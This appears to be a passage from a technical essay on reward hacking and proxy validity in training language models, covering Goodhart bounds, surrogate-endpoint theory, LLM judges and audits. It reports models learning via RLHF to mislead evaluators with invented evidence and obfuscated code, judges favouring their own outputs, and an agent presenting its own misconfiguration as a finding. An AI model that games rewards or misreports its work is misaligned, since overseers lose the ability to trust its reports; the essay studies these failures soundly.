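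Like the toy judge, a reward model can have a small average error on ordinary outputs and still overrate a rare output that optimisation then makes common. Developers can't rule this out by requiring a smaller average error, because language models assign many bad answers probabilities below one in a trillion, and developers can't measure the reward model's error on such rare answers with any practical dataset.

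A reward can also fit the data as well as possible and still be wrong. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves this for an agent with three states. In one version, a waiting agent has a 10 per cent chance of an opportunity at each step. If the agent takes the opportunity, it loses 1 point, gains 5 points at the next step, and then waits again. The best policy averages 0.33 points per step.

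Now suppose raters compare the agent's states by how much reward is likely to follow. The reward that best fits their comparisons is 0 for waiting, 3.3 for the costly step and 4.7 for the payoff. The costly step scores high because it leads to the payoff. A policy that maximises this fitted reward stays at the costly step forever. It collects 3.3 fitted points per step, compared with 0.7 for the best policy, but loses 1 real point every time. More comparisons of the same kind wouldn't help. The developer could find the problem on a weak system by checking what the raters were judging, but the policy's behaviour would show it only after the policy had learned to stay at the costly step.

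Sometimes no learning method could do well, because different true rewards would produce nearly the same data. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) constructs a case with many prompts and two possible actions for each, where a hidden sign determines which action is better. Reversing one sign changes the probability of any event in the training data by at most one half. If both signs are equally likely, no method can identify the right one more than 75 per cent of the time. So for some true reward, the learned policy's expected regret (its shortfall from the best policy) is at least a quarter of the largest possible regret. If outputs from weak systems cannot distinguish two true rewards that disagree about a stronger system, validation on those outputs can't show which is right.

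### Rare outputs with extreme scores

Developers usually limit optimisation with a KL penalty. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that the penalty's effectiveness depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. They treat the proxy score as the true quality plus an error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of a value above x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x, and light-tailed otherwise. If the error is heavy-tailed and quality is light-tailed, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average score and a KL divergence close to zero, yet have average quality no better than before.

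For example, suppose an ordinary output scores above x with probability 1/x³, for x of at least 1. One output in a billion then scores above 1,000, and these outputs average 1,500. A policy that produces them 1 per cent of the time, and otherwise draws from the old distribution, raises its average score by 15 points. Its divergence from the old distribution is only 0.15 nats, because 99 per cent of its outputs still come from there. If the policy instead produces outputs that score above 100,000, once in ten thousand times, the gain is still 15 points but the divergence falls to 0.0024 nats. If ordinary scores had a normal distribution with the same spread, the same gain would take at least 150 nats.

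A policy that exploits the proxy rarely but severely can therefore incur almost no KL penalty. Other policies can also score well, though, and Kwa and colleagues say that the outcome depends on how training proceeds. Training might never find the rare outputs that exploit the proxy.

If the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the KL penalty raises the optimal policy's true quality without limit. Independence matters here. In one of their examples, quality follows a standard normal distribution and the score is correct on average at every quality level. But the error is zero except for outputs within one standard deviation of average quality, where it has a variance of 4. The highest scores then come almost entirely from mediocre outputs with large errors. As the score rises, average quality approaches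 1, the top of the noisy range, and never passes it. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but the highest scores favour the best of the mediocre outputs.)

Kwa and colleagues also looked at the tails of real reward models. They scored 16,000 answers from Llama 7B-chat with Starling 7B-alpha, a reward model of similar size, and the scores looked approximately normal. They then searched for text with unusually high scores. A policy that produced the best text they found in 1 per cent of its answers would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats from the original model, and its average score would rise by only about 0.02 points, so the text was not an easy way to exploit the reward model.

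This is only mildly reassuring, because the researchers measured the tails of the score rather than of the error, and a sample of 16,000 contains little information about outputs much rarer than one in 16,000. A stronger policy may produce such outputs routinely. The independence assumption already looks doubtful for weak systems. If rewards were light-tailed and errors were independent of quality, the gold score should not have fallen in Gao and colleagues' 2022 experiments, but it did. Kwa and colleagues themselves suggest that errors and quality were related in those experiments.

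A developer can rule out heavy tails by capping the score, but a cap causes other errors when the true outcome has extreme values. For instance, a trading agent with capped rewards has no reason to prefer a large loss to a huge one if both are beyond the cap.

### How much optimisation a correlation can support

A different measure of divergence gives a guarantee that needs no assumption about tails or independence. The chi-squared divergence between a new policy π and an old policy π₀ is

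χ² = Σ (π(y) − π₀(y))² / π₀(y)

with the sum over all outputs y. It equals the average of π(y)/π₀(y) over the new policy's outputs, minus 1. KL divergence averages the logarithm of that ratio, so chi-squared penalises large increases in rare outputs much more heavily.

Suppose a developer has measured a positive correlation r between proxy and true scores on the old policy's outputs. Let S and T be the proxy and true scores, rescaled so that each has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 under the old policy. Let g and t be the new policy's averages of S and T, so that both are gains over the old policy in standard deviations. The aim is to find how low t can be.

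Consider the difference D = S − rT. Under the old policy its average is 0 and its variance is 1 + r² − 2r², which is 1 − r². Under the new policy its average is g − rt, so

g − rt = Σ (π(y) − π₀(y)) · D(y)

Multiply and divide each term by the square root of π₀(y). The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits a sum of products by the product of the two root sums of squares, then gives

g − rt ≤ √(1 − r²) · √χ²

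and rearranging gives

t ≥ (g − √((1 − r²)·χ²)) / r

The right-hand side is positive, which guarantees a true gain, if

χ² < g² / (1 − r²)

This bound agrees with the main theorem of *Correlated Proxies*, which Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan prove by the same steps. It is a lower bound on the gain, whereas Aouad and colleagues' law gives an upper bound on the gain that a set of comparisons can support.

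Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, later calculated the worst true reward that still has the measured correlation. Their floor is

t ≥ r·g − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − g²)

This floor is higher than the first when χ² is small, but both reach zero at the same point. Beyond that point, the new policy could be worse than the old one under the true reward, even with a correlation of r.

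Best-of-n sampling makes a convenient example. It makes an output whose score exceeds a fraction u of the old policy's outputs n·u^(n−1) times as likely as before. The average square of that ratio under the old policy is n²/(2n − 1), and subtracting 1 gives

χ² = (n − 1)² / (2n − 1)

If proxy scores are normally distributed, g is the expected maximum of n standard normal draws. For r = 0.8, 1 − r² is 0.36, and the results are as follows.

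| | n = 4 | n = 16 | n = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy gain g | 1.03 | 1.77 | 2.07 |
| χ² | 1.3 | 7.3 | 15.3 |
| Limit, g²/0.36 | 2.9 | 8.7 | 11.9 |
| Lowest possible true gain | 0.54 | 0.19 | −0.33 |
| True gain if both scores are jointly normal | 0.82 | 1.41 | 1.66 |

The guarantee holds up to n = 21. For larger n, best-of-n may still improve the true outcome, and in the jointly normal case the improvement keeps growing with n, but the correlation no longer guarantees any improvement. Extending the guarantee to best-of-1,000 would require a correlation above 0.989.

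In the worst case at n = 32, outputs that score more than two standard deviations above average have below-average true quality. Only 2.3 per cent of the old policy's outputs score that high, so they barely affect the correlation r, but best-of-32 picks one of them 52 per cent of the time. A random sample of 500 labelled outputs would contain about eleven of them. Best-of-n only reweights existing outputs by score, so the average true quality at each score predicts its result. A developer who plans to use it can therefore learn more by labelling extra high-scoring outputs than by estimating r more precisely.

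The guarantee stops applying sooner when the policy is the exact solution to KL-regularised reward maximisation. If scores are normally distributed, a proxy gain of g standard deviations requires a KL divergence of g²/2 and gives a chi-squared divergence of e^(g²) − 1. With a correlation of r = 0.8, the chi-squared divergence exceeds the limit at a gain of about 1.34 standard deviations, where the KL divergence is 0.9 nats. At 10 nats, the chi-squared divergence is about 485 million and the limit is 56. The correlation would have to be about 0.99999998 for the guarantee to still apply at that point.

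For an agent that acts over many steps, the divergence has to compare how often the two policies reach each situation and take each action there, not just their choices within each situation. In a simulation of insulin dosing, a policy that gives slightly less insulin each time can leave patients with blood sugar far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty on differences in individual choices can guarantee a gain in true reward for such agents.

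In their insulin experiment, the starting policy had a true reward of −72.6 (in thousands), and optimising the proxy without a penalty reduced it to −599. A chi-squared penalty on individual choices gave −74.8, slightly worse than the starting policy. Applying the penalty to situations and actions together gave −47.6, close to the −43.4 the researchers got by training on the true reward. As Liu, Sun and Zheng point out, the researchers chose the strength of the penalty using the true reward, which a developer usually can't do.

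### Outputs the weaker policy never produces

The chi-squared bound assumes that the new policy produces only outputs the old one could produce. If the old policy gives a certain answer once in a trillion times and the new one gives it 1 per cent of the time, that answer alone adds 0.01² × 10¹², or 100 million, to χ². With r = 0.8, the proxy gain would then have to exceed 6,000 standard deviations to guarantee any true gain. If the old policy never gives the answer, χ² is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing.

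A better proof wouldn't remove this failure, because the correlation is calculated from the old policy's outputs and doesn't depend on the true value of any output that policy never produces. Liu, Sun and Zheng note that the worst-case true reward on such outputs can be arbitrarily bad.

A language model gives almost every sequence of words some probability, but this helps little. If a new policy makes each word of a 200-word answer twice as likely as the old policy did, it makes the whole answer about 10⁶⁰ times as likely. A correct solution to a problem that the weak policy can't solve may well be such an answer, so the bound excludes much of what makes a stronger policy worth having.

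Developers can test most of the other assumptions on the weak system. They can estimate r from gold labels on its outputs. For a chatbot, they can estimate χ² from the two models' output probabilities, although a few very unlikely outputs can dominate the estimate. For agents, they have to train a separate network to estimate how much more often the new policy reaches each situation than the old one does. Liu, Sun and Zheng found that policies trained with Laidlaw and colleagues' method still visited situations that the old policy never reached. Training the estimating network more thoroughly substantially reduced these visits.

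A developer could also advance in stages, using each accepted policy as the reference for the next. Each stage would need its own correlation, measured with gold labels on the new reference policy's outputs. Even then, the method might permit no progress. Laidlaw and colleagues construct cases in which no policy has a floor above zero, even though a new policy improves both the proxy and gold scores using only familiar outputs.

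### Stopping before the true reward can fall

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a rule for when to stop training. It represents each policy as a point whose coordinates are the policy's visit counts. A reward is a direction in the same space, and a policy's average reward increases as its point moves in that direction. The rule requires an upper limit θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward.

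If a training step makes an angle φ with the proxy's direction, its angle with the true reward's direction is at most φ + θ. As long as that sum is no more than 90 degrees, the step can't reduce the true reward. This condition is equivalent to cos φ ≥ sin θ. The developer can observe cos φ as the proxy gain per unit of distance moved, divided by the largest gain that any direction offers. Training should therefore stop when

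(proxy gain) / (distance moved) < sin θ × (largest possible gain per unit of distance)

Early in training, the policy can usually move straight in the proxy's direction. It later reaches a boundary, for instance when the probability of some action hits zero, and has to turn and move along the boundary. After each turn, the proxy rises more slowly per unit of distance, and the true reward is more likely to fall.

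The chi-squared bound has the same geometry. It guarantees a gain when g/√χ² > √(1 − r²), and the right-hand side equals sin θ if r = cos θ. A correlation of 0.8 corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees and a stopping threshold of 60 per cent of the steepest gain. But chi-squared divergence becomes very large when a policy moves towards outputs that used to be rare, whereas the ordinary distance that Karwowski and colleagues use stays finite.

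The finite distance has a drawback, because the angle depends on the rewards for every action in every situation, including situations that no existing policy has reached. Gold labels from a weak system can test only some of those rewards, and a stronger policy may reach situations where the untested ones apply. Karwowski and colleagues warn that if the true angle is larger than θ, the rule may in the worst case prevent nothing.

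Tests of the rule used small simulated worlds, such as grids and branching trees. Optimising the proxy eventually reduced the true reward in 19.3 per cent of 30,400 data points. The stopping rule prevented every such fall, but it lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The rule stops optimisation as soon as any possible true reward within the angle could fall, even though most would still be rising. It is therefore most suitable when a fall would be much worse than a missed improvement.

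### Carrying a relationship over to a new setting

Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim developed a theory of transportability, which identifies when researchers can combine findings from one setting with limited data from another to estimate an effect in the second. To apply it, researchers state which parts of the process may differ between the settings and which stay the same. *Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments* (Margueritte, Krijthe and colleagues, 2026) sets out conditions of this kind for surrogates.

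They start with data from one population and want to predict a treatment's effect in a later trial. Let X be what researchers know about a patient beforehand, S the surrogate measurements and T the true outcome. Three conditions allow the prediction:

- In the original data, patients with the same X who received different treatments are otherwise comparable.
- Given X and S, the treatment provides no further information about T, which is Prentice's last condition with background information added.
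- For patients with the same X, each treatment has the same effect on S in both populations, and the same X and S predict the same T.

For a reward proxy, X is the type of prompt and S is the score. A developer can run both policies on the same prompts, which takes care of comparability, and can observe the new policy's scores directly instead of predicting them. The estimate of its average quality is then

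Σ p(x) · Σ p(s | x) · h(x, s)

where p(x) is the share of each type of prompt, p(s | x) is how often the new policy gets score s on it, and h(x, s) is the average quality of the old policy's outputs for that type and score. The remaining assumption is that h is also right for the new policy.

In the earlier example with easy and hard prompts, both policies answer 80 per cent of easy prompts and 20 per cent of hard ones well, but the new policy also scores high on 60 per cent of the hard ones. A developer who ignores difficulty predicts that 68 per cent of the new policy's answers are good, but the true figure is 50 per cent.

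Accounting for difficulty removes that error but reveals a gap in the data. The old policy never produced high-scoring answers to hard prompts, which make up 30 per cent of the new policy's answers. Among the rest, good answers to easy prompts make up 40 per cent of the new policy's total, and good low-scoring answers to hard prompts make up 4 per cent. The overall share of good answers could therefore be anywhere from 44 to 74 per cent. A developer can narrow that range by labelling even a small sample of the high-scoring answers to hard prompts.

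Margueritte and colleagues note that Prentice's condition is more plausible when S includes several relevant measurements instead of one. But with a language model, each extra measurement makes it more likely that the new policy's outputs fall into groups that contain no outputs from the old policy. If S is the whole text of an answer, the condition holds by definition, but hardly any of the new policy's answers have labels from the old policy's data.

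Data from weak systems can show whether h was the same for two existing policies. Whether h is also the same for a stronger policy depends on how that policy gets its scores. If it has learned to write more persuasively without being more accurate, h is wrong for its outputs, and the formula will overestimate their quality. Only gold scores for the new policy's outputs can fully test whether h still holds. The same is true of the condition of no hidden loss, which helps to exclude the surrogate paradox.

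### Planning for the worst case

When data don't determine a relationship, a developer can choose the option that does best in the worst case consistent with the data. Liu and colleagues do this when they weight a surrogate to predict individual patients' benefits, where the unknown is how each patient would have fared under the other treatment.

This unknown can matter a great deal. Suppose that S and T each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 under both treatments, with a correlation of 0.5. Each patient's S + T could be the same under both treatments, while S − T changes only its sign. Every improvement in the surrogate would then come with an equal loss in the true outcome, even though the surrogate predicts the outcome moderately well within each treatment group. If the analyst allows for such a relationship, Liu and colleagues' method gives the surrogate no weight.

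Liu and colleagues also adapt the result to a new population by reweighting the original patients to match the new population's mix of characteristics. They assume that for patients with the same characteristics, the surrogate and the outcome behave as they did in the original trial. A developer could use the same adjustment if a validated chatbot is about to receive more medical questions, provided the original data included enough of them. The adjustment doesn't cover a more capable chatbot, which corresponds to a new treatment rather than a new group of patients.

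Liu, Sun and Zheng train the policy to maximise their floor on the true gain, which protects it against every true reward that has a correlation of r with the proxy under the old policy. In their simulations, the resulting policies did better in the worst case than those trained with Laidlaw and colleagues' method. They chose r by trying several values, and they say there is no principled way to select the best one.

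Assuming a smaller set of possible true rewards gives stronger guarantees but requires more knowledge of the true reward. Liu, Sun and Zheng also try assuming that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as journey time and acceleration in the traffic simulation. The policies trained this way did best when the assumption was correct, but lost part of their advantage when the true reward included features left out of training. A developer who expects a stronger policy to find new kinds of behaviour has to include features for those behaviours in advance, and data from weak systems can't show which features are missing.

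## Whether the true outcome can still be judged

Prentice's regression, the trial-level model and the worst-case bounds all compare the proxy with a gold score and assume that score is correct. That was reasonable in CAST and ILLUMINATE, because doctors record a death the same way whatever drug the patient took. But someone has to judge the quality of a legal memo or a research plan, and judging it well may get harder as the policy learns to write more convincingly.

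The gold score can then share the proxy's errors. Suppose an old policy gives 600 right answers out of 1,000, and 50 of its 400 wrong answers are so convincing that both the reward model and the human evaluators accept them. A new policy also gives 600 right answers, but 250 of its 400 wrong answers are that convincing.

| Out of 1,000 answers | Old policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 600 | 600 |
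| Reward model accepts | 650 | 850 |
| Evaluators accept | 650 | 850 |

The reward model agrees with the evaluators on every answer, so it passes Prentice's last condition. If other changes to the system worked in the same way, the reward model's trial-level R² would be 1. Both measurements show a gain of 20 points, but the true gain is zero. More labels from the same evaluators would only repeat the mistake.

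### Evaluators' errors after training

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how ordinary training changes evaluators' error rates. They used PPO to train 7-billion-parameter models on two tasks with known right answers. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the coding task, it wrote a program.

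Thirty-five freelancers had three minutes to judge each answer to a reading question. Ten students had ten minutes for each program and could run it on tests they wrote themselves. The researchers sampled 250 questions per task, paid more for correct verdicts, and didn't tell the evaluators whether an output came from the model before or after training.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Share of wrong outputs accepted |
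|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model fitted to verdicts on similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model fitted to general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Coding, passing the two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but correctness barely improved. After training with the first reward model, the evaluators' judgments were less accurate than chance. Reduced effort doesn't explain this, since evaluators used the full three minutes on answers to the reading questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The trained coding model wrote tangled, hard-to-read programs, and its wrong programs could pass every test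 an evaluator thought of.

The coding reward shows how a proxy can miss the same errors as human evaluators. Wen and colleagues chose it because evaluators mostly relied on two or three simple tests. Its correlation with the evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 between two evaluators. Actual correctness correlated with those verdicts at only 0.49. A developer who validated this proxy against the evaluators would have found that it matched their verdicts nearly as well as another person did.

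When Wen and colleagues trained on actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their wrong outputs misled people far less often. So the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, was probably the cause.

Groups of three to five people with no time limit determined the right answers in the reading task, so careful readers could still judge the outcome. The experiment shows that hurried evaluators' judgments are a poor gold measure, at least for small models on these two tasks. But giving evaluators enough time costs more as the work gets longer. Kinniment and colleagues report that the capabilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and "getting harder to measure".

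### Judges that make the policy's mistakes

Language-model judges are much cheaper than careful readers. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) observes that most evaluation pipelines either treat such a judge's verdicts as ground truth or apply rough corrections, such as combining several prompts. This is risky if the judge and the policy make the same mistakes.

Suppose a judge answers ten-option questions itself and accepts any answer that matches its own. The judge and the policy are each right 90 per cent of the time. If their errors are unrelated, the judge accepts about one in 90 of the policy's wrong answers. If the judge makes the same mistake on half of the questions the policy gets wrong, it accepts half of the wrong answers. The judge's accuracy is 90 per cent in both cases, so a benchmark that measures accuracy wouldn't reveal the difference.

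Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar models' mistakes are, using a score that allows for accuracy. Two models that are each right on 90 per cent of ten-option questions would agree on 81.1 per cent if their errors were unrelated. If they actually agree on 90 per cent, their similarity is

(90 − 81.1) / (100 − 81.1) = 0.47

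The full version also uses the probability that each model gives to each option.

The researchers studied how 130 models from a public leaderboard answered two broad sets of multiple-choice questions. They sorted the models into five groups by performance and compared each one only with models from other developers in the same group, so that a shared developer couldn't explain any similarity in their mistakes. The more capable models made more similar mistakes. The researchers also found that judges favour models similar to themselves.

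Part of this trend may come from the questions, because as models improve, more of their remaining errors may fall on ambiguous questions or ones with a wrong answer key, where good models would have good reason to agree. The evidence also comes from multiple-choice tests, so it may not apply to long pieces of work. Still, a developer can't assume that a stronger judge's errors will be more independent.

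Some gold scores already come partly from the judge's own model family. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) tested judges on 54 directories of code. Human experts scored 15 of them, and a model calibrated against those experts scored the other 39. All the agents and judges belonged to one model family. As the paper acknowledges, its agreement figures therefore mostly measure agreement with another model.

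Retraining the judge may not help either. Wang and colleagues argue that when developers update a policy and its judge together, the two often end up with the same blind spots instead of losing them.

### How a small bias reverses a result

A judge doesn't have to share many of the policy's errors to mislead. It only has to treat two systems slightly differently. In an example from Schultzberg, 63 per cent of the old system's outputs are good and 65 per cent of the new system's are, a true gain of 2.0 points. The judge passes 90 per cent of the old system's good outputs but only 87 per cent of the new system's, perhaps because it dislikes their style. It passes 5 per cent of bad outputs from either system. The pass rates are

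Old: 0.90 × 0.63 + 0.05 × 0.37 = 58.55 per cent

New: 0.87 × 0.65 + 0.05 × 0.35 = 58.30 per cent

The judge therefore shows a loss of 0.25 points. With equal sensitivity it would have shown a gain of 1.70 points (0.85 × 2.0), because its errors shrink every difference by 15 per cent. The 3-point gap in sensitivity subtracts 1.95 points (3 × 0.65). Any gap above about 2.6 points would turn the gain into a loss.

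A larger evaluation makes the wrong conclusion more likely. If the developer draws separate tasks for each system, the chance of seeing a loss is as follows.

| Tasks per system | Standard error of the difference | Chance that the new system looks worse |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.2 points | 55% |
| 10,000 | 0.70 points | 64% |
| 100,000 | 0.22 points | 87% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.07 points | 99.98% |

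Adding tasks reduces the random error around −0.25 but doesn't move that figure towards 2.0. If the developer knows only that the judge's error rates differ by at most 3 points between the systems, the true effect could be anything from a loss of 3.8 points to a gain of 3.2.

The bias can also favour the new system. Suppose 35 per cent of its outputs are bad and the judge becomes 18.3 percentage points more likely to accept a bad output, the increase Wen and colleagues found for coding. The measured pass rate then rises by 6.4 percentage points with no improvement in quality.

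Schultzberg's remedy is to have people label outputs from both systems and estimate the judge's error rates separately for each. An 80% chance of detecting the 3-point gap in sensitivity would require about 1,800 good outputs from each system. The labels also have to be right, which is doubtful if the new system's outputs mislead people as well as the judge.

### How many expert labels a judge can replace

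Developers can combine a few expert labels with many cheap verdicts from an AI judge, using the labels to correct the judge's bias. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, prove that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it judges, no correction method can reduce the number of expert labels needed by more than half.

Let ρ be the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. With unlimited verdicts, the best linear correction multiplies the variance of an estimate based on labels alone by 1 − ρ², so the developer needs only that fraction of the labels for the same precision. If the judge is no more accurate than the model, whose accuracy is p, it is wrong about at least a fraction 1 − p of the answers.

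For a judge that does better than chance, the correlation is highest when it makes no more errors than that, and all of them are rejections of right answers. It then accepts a share 2p − 1 of the answers, every one of them right, which gives

ρ² = 1 − 1/(2p)

The share of labels still needed is 1/(2p), which is at least one half because p can't exceed 1.

Suppose a developer would need 1,000 expert labels without a judge. The third column applies if the judge wrongly accepts as many answers as it wrongly rejects.

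| Model's accuracy | Judge's accuracy | Labels needed, balanced errors | Labels needed, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 95% | 288 | 250 |
| 80% | 80% | 859 | 625 |
| 95% | 95% | 776 | 526 |

A judge with 95 per cent accuracy saves most of the expert labelling for the weaker model but less than a quarter of it for the stronger one, if the judge's errors are balanced. The judge is equally accurate in both cases, but the stronger model makes so few errors that the judge's errors are just as common. Expert labelling therefore gets harder to avoid as models improve.

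### Benchmark leaders on real work

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tested models on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects (Hong, Burnham and Bye, *We tried to automate Epoch*, October 2026). Graders used the standards that Epoch applies to its employees, and a score of 100 per cent meant that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65 per cent.

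*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November) reported results for six models, including the two in its title. None met the employee standard, not even the two that lead Epoch's own index of benchmark results. The index alone shows which models lead, but not that their work falls short of what Epoch accepts from its staff. One employer's tasks can't show how large this gap is elsewhere, but the result is a reason not to use a benchmark index as the gold score for open-ended work.

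Using the models as graders would have been risky. Schultzberg cites evidence that language-model judges favour their own output, so the models might have ranked their own work above better work by people.

A plausible report can also contain a mistake that only someone familiar with the work would look for. In one pilot experiment, Hong and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra had set the token budget, the limit on how much a model can write, too low for the models it was testing, so 22 per cent of runs returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A grader who read only the conclusion could have given it credit for a discovery.

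### Choosing a gold measure

An imperfect gold measure can be used to compare policies only if its errors are about equally common whichever policy produced the work, or if the developer knows how much the error rates differ. The main options meet this requirement to different degrees.

| Gold measure | Where it applies | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests | Code and other work with checkable behaviour | Requirements that nobody wrote a test for |
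| Machine-checked proofs | Mathematics and formally specified software | Whether the formal statement matches what people wanted |
| Delayed real-world results | Work with measurable consequences | Rare harms, and anything that takes too long to appear |
| Expert panels | Open-ended work such as strategy or design | Errors that experts miss in the time they have |
| Assisted judging | Work too long or complex for unaided people | Errors that the assistant shares with the policy |

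A program's results on hidden tests don't depend on how persuasive or tidy it looks, but the tests can miss errors they don't cover. The coding problems that Wen and colleagues used had 34 tests each on average, while evaluators typically wrote only two or three, so a wrong program could pass the evaluators' tests and fail the hidden ones. *SpecBench* similarly used hidden tests to check whether features worked together. Tests of behaviour don't measure whether other programmers can maintain the code. Hidden tests also become less useful if developers repeatedly use them to select systems, because that selection is itself a form of optimisation.

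A proof checker, such as the one in the programming language Lean, verifies every logical step, so a stronger policy can't get a false proof accepted by writing it more persuasively. People still have to check that the statement being proved captures what they want. Suppose a specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list provably meets it. The specification also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input. Most of what people want from a chatbot has no formal statement.

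Measuring real-world results avoids the need to judge the work itself. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which AI agents tried to invent a machine-learning technique as good as one in a human-written paper they had never seen. The test measured how much each technique improved performance. The best agents achieved 15 per cent of the human technique's gain, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. The article's subtitle, "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise", is a warning against relying on the agents' own accounts.

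In this case the result was available soon after the work, but often it isn't. If a result takes a year to appear, newer systems will have long overtaken the one it describes. Measuring rare harms also takes a lot of data. To be 95 per cent confident that a chatbot makes a serious error in fewer than one conversation in 10,000, a developer needs about 30,000 conversations with no serious errors. And if the result is a customer's rating, it is still an opinion that a persuasive system can influence.

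Expert panels cover the widest range of work, but pooling their judgments helps only if the experts are usually right and their errors are mostly independent. If five evaluators each have an independent 30 per cent chance of being wrong, a majority vote is wrong 16 per cent of the time. If each has a 58.5 per cent chance, the highest error rate in the reading experiment, the majority is wrong 66 per cent of the time. In that case, giving evaluators more time would help more than adding people.

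Panels are also hard to repeat. *EuroExec* (2026), which had experts grade models on business decisions, warns that another group of evaluators would produce different numbers, and that extending the results to newer models is infeasible once the original experts are unavailable. A developer can partly solve this by storing old outputs and having each new panel grade them alongside the new ones, without telling the panel which are which.

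Assisted judging gives people AI tools that criticise an output, write tests for it or break the task into smaller parts. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) surveys a related approach, in which an AI judge bases its verdict on explicit checks instead of only reading the output. These checks are most useful when they produce evidence a person can confirm quickly, such as an input that crashes the program or a quotation that doesn't appear in the source. A verdict without such evidence adds little if the AI giving it has the same blind spots as the policy being judged.

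Developers can test assisted judging by planting errors and counting how many the evaluators find, but planted errors may be easier to catch than those that arise in training. Wen and colleagues found such a gap with a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It almost perfectly recognised flawed programs from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but did little better than chance on programs from their own RLHF-trained model. A more convincing test uses errors that the new policy made on tasks where hidden tests or slower expert checks have established the right answer.

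## Auditing the stronger system and deciding how far to trust the proxy

If a developer has a gold measure that still works on the stronger system's outputs, they can test whether the proxy carries over instead of assuming it does. They can label a small sample of those outputs with the gold measure and check whether the proxy's scores relate to the labels as they did on the weaker systems.

### Calibrate, label, then decide

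*Causal Judge Evaluation*, by Eddie Landesberg and Manjari Narayan, turns this idea into a procedure. The developer first labels a sample of one policy's outputs and fits a curve, f, that converts the judge's score into an expected gold score. The fitting method is isotonic regression, which finds the best curve that never falls as the judge's score rises. If outputs that score 60 have an average gold score of 0.50, and an equal number that score 70 average 0.46, the curve assigns 0.48 to both. The curve can also account for answer length, because judges often favour long answers.

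The new policy then answers the prompts, the judge scores every answer, and the average of f over those answers is the estimate of the policy's quality. Experts label a small random sample of the new answers. The residual for each one is its gold score minus the value that f predicted. Over all of the new policy's outputs,

true quality − estimated quality = average residual

The estimate is unbiased only if the average residual is zero. If the sample shows no sign of bias, the developer reuses the curve. Otherwise, the developer either fits a new curve to labels from the new policy or doesn't report an absolute figure for that policy.

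Suppose the estimate is 0.74 and 283 labelled answers have an average residual of −0.06 with a standard deviation of 0.3. The 95 per cent interval for the bias runs from −0.095 to −0.025, so the audit fails. The developer could subtract 0.06 and report 0.68, which would be right on average. Landesberg and Narayan prefer to refit the curve, because a single correction can leave errors at particular scores.

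Passing is a weaker condition than Prentice's because errors in different groups can cancel. If the judge underrates answers to easy prompts by 0.05 and overrates answers to hard ones by 0.20, and a fifth of the prompts are hard, the average residual is zero. If hard prompts later make up half the prompts, the estimate will be 0.075 too high. Testing the residuals separately for each tenth of the score range, or for each type of prompt, can reveal such errors but requires more labels.

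### Five policies and one failed audit

Landesberg and Narayan tried the procedure on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people chat with anonymous language models. The judge was GPT-4.1 nano, and they fitted the curve to answers from Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. They then audited four other policies: the same model with a different random seed, the same model with a different system prompt, Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, and a policy designed to give confusing, low-quality answers.

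The first three passed. The deliberately unhelpful policy failed, with an average residual of −0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the calibrated judge greatly overrated it. The policy still belonged at the bottom of the ranking. The researchers kept the ranking but refused to report the policy's absolute quality.

About ten labels would be enough to find a bias that large if the residuals have a standard deviation of 0.3. A capable policy that has learned what the judge scores highly would be a harder test, but none of the five policies was trained against the judge. The 405-billion-parameter model is the closest to a stronger successor, although it comes from an earlier release than the 70-billion-parameter model and may not be much more capable. Its pass is encouraging, but it is only one case.

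The gold scores also came from a model, GPT-5. If GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 nano mis-score an answer by the same amount, its residual is zero and the audit misses the error. The main study therefore shows that an audit can detect when a cheap model's scores stop predicting an expensive model's scores. A smaller experiment on programming problems used unit tests as the gold measure. When GPT-4o mini judged its own programs, the average residual was −0.065, a significant bias in its own favour.

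With gold labels for 5 per cent of the answers, the method ranked 99 per cent of policy pairs correctly at a fourteenth of the cost of labelling everything. Its average accuracy across all sample sizes and labelling rates was 94 per cent. The costs exclude the audits, which initially add another 10 to 20 per cent.

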